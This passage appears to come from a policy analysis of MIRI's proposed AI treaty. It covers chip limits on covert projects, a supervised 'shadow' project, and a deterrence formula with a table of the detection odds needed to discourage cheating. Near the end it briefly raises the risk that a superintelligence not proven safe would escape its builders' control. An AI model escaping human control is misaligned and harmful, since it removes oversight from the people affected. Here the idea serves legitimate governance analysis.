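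Scarce chips alone would not slow research much. MIRI cites early evidence that researchers developed about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and a covert project would have only its own limited hardware to test it on.

Other governments would also know less and less about what the hidden chips could do. One suggestion is to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with the same number of chips that a cheat might have. Governments could then estimate how much time they had left, which they need to know to set a detection time. But a successful shadow project would create the dangerous system the treaty exists to prevent, and MIRI takes no firm position on whether to try one.

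The argument for tolerating leakage is weaker under a verified-deployment rule, because a hidden project could break the rule on its first day, without any training or new research. At the speeds in the earlier example, 10,000 H100s could run about 25,000 copies of an existing trillion-parameter model.

### What chance of detection would deter a state?

A state that expects inspectors to catch it may never start. Suppose that a covert project has a chance $s$ of succeeding if nobody finds it, that success is worth $G$ to the state, and that being caught in time costs it $L$. Cheating is worthwhile on average unless the chance of timely detection is at least

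$$p^* = \frac{sG}{sG + L}$$

| Gain compared with the cost of being caught | Detection chance needed if the project is sure to work | Needed if it has a 10% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | 5% |
| Equal | 50% | 9% |
| 10 times | 91% | 50% |
| 100 times | 99% | 91% |

Fairly weak inspections are enough to deter a state that expects a modest gain from a hidden project. The invented sources above, with a 64% chance of finding the slower project in time, would deter a state whose expected gain was less than about 1.8 times its loss if caught. A government that expected lasting dominance over its rivals might value success at 100 times that loss. Deterring it would require a 99% chance of finding the project in time, and nothing in the published research suggests that inspectors could reach that level.

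The right-hand column shows why MIRI considers denial as well as punishment. Keeping a hidden project short of chips and researchers makes it less likely to succeed, which can deter a state even when detection is far from certain. Plan A also relies on this, because it predicts that a covert project would trail the legal ones for more than a decade.

Harsher penalties would also help, up to a point. MIRI expects that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would threaten almost anything to prevent it, including destroying data centers. But a threat deters a state only if the state believes it. If a state thinks others would act on only half of their discoveries, even certain detection means only a 50% chance of punishment, which deters cheating only when the gain is no larger than the loss from being punished. A late penalty may not work at all, because a state that had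 already gained a decisive advantage might be able to prevent others from imposing it.

The calculation also assumes that a state cheats for gain. It might instead cheat because it fears its rival is cheating, in which case better detection would help by reassuring it. Or its leaders might see no gain in cheating, because they believe a superintelligence not proven safe would escape their control too and leave them worse off. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that relying on this belief would require each government to refuse to build such a system even when it believed the other could build one in secret, which takes much more conviction than supporting a treaty that binds both sides.
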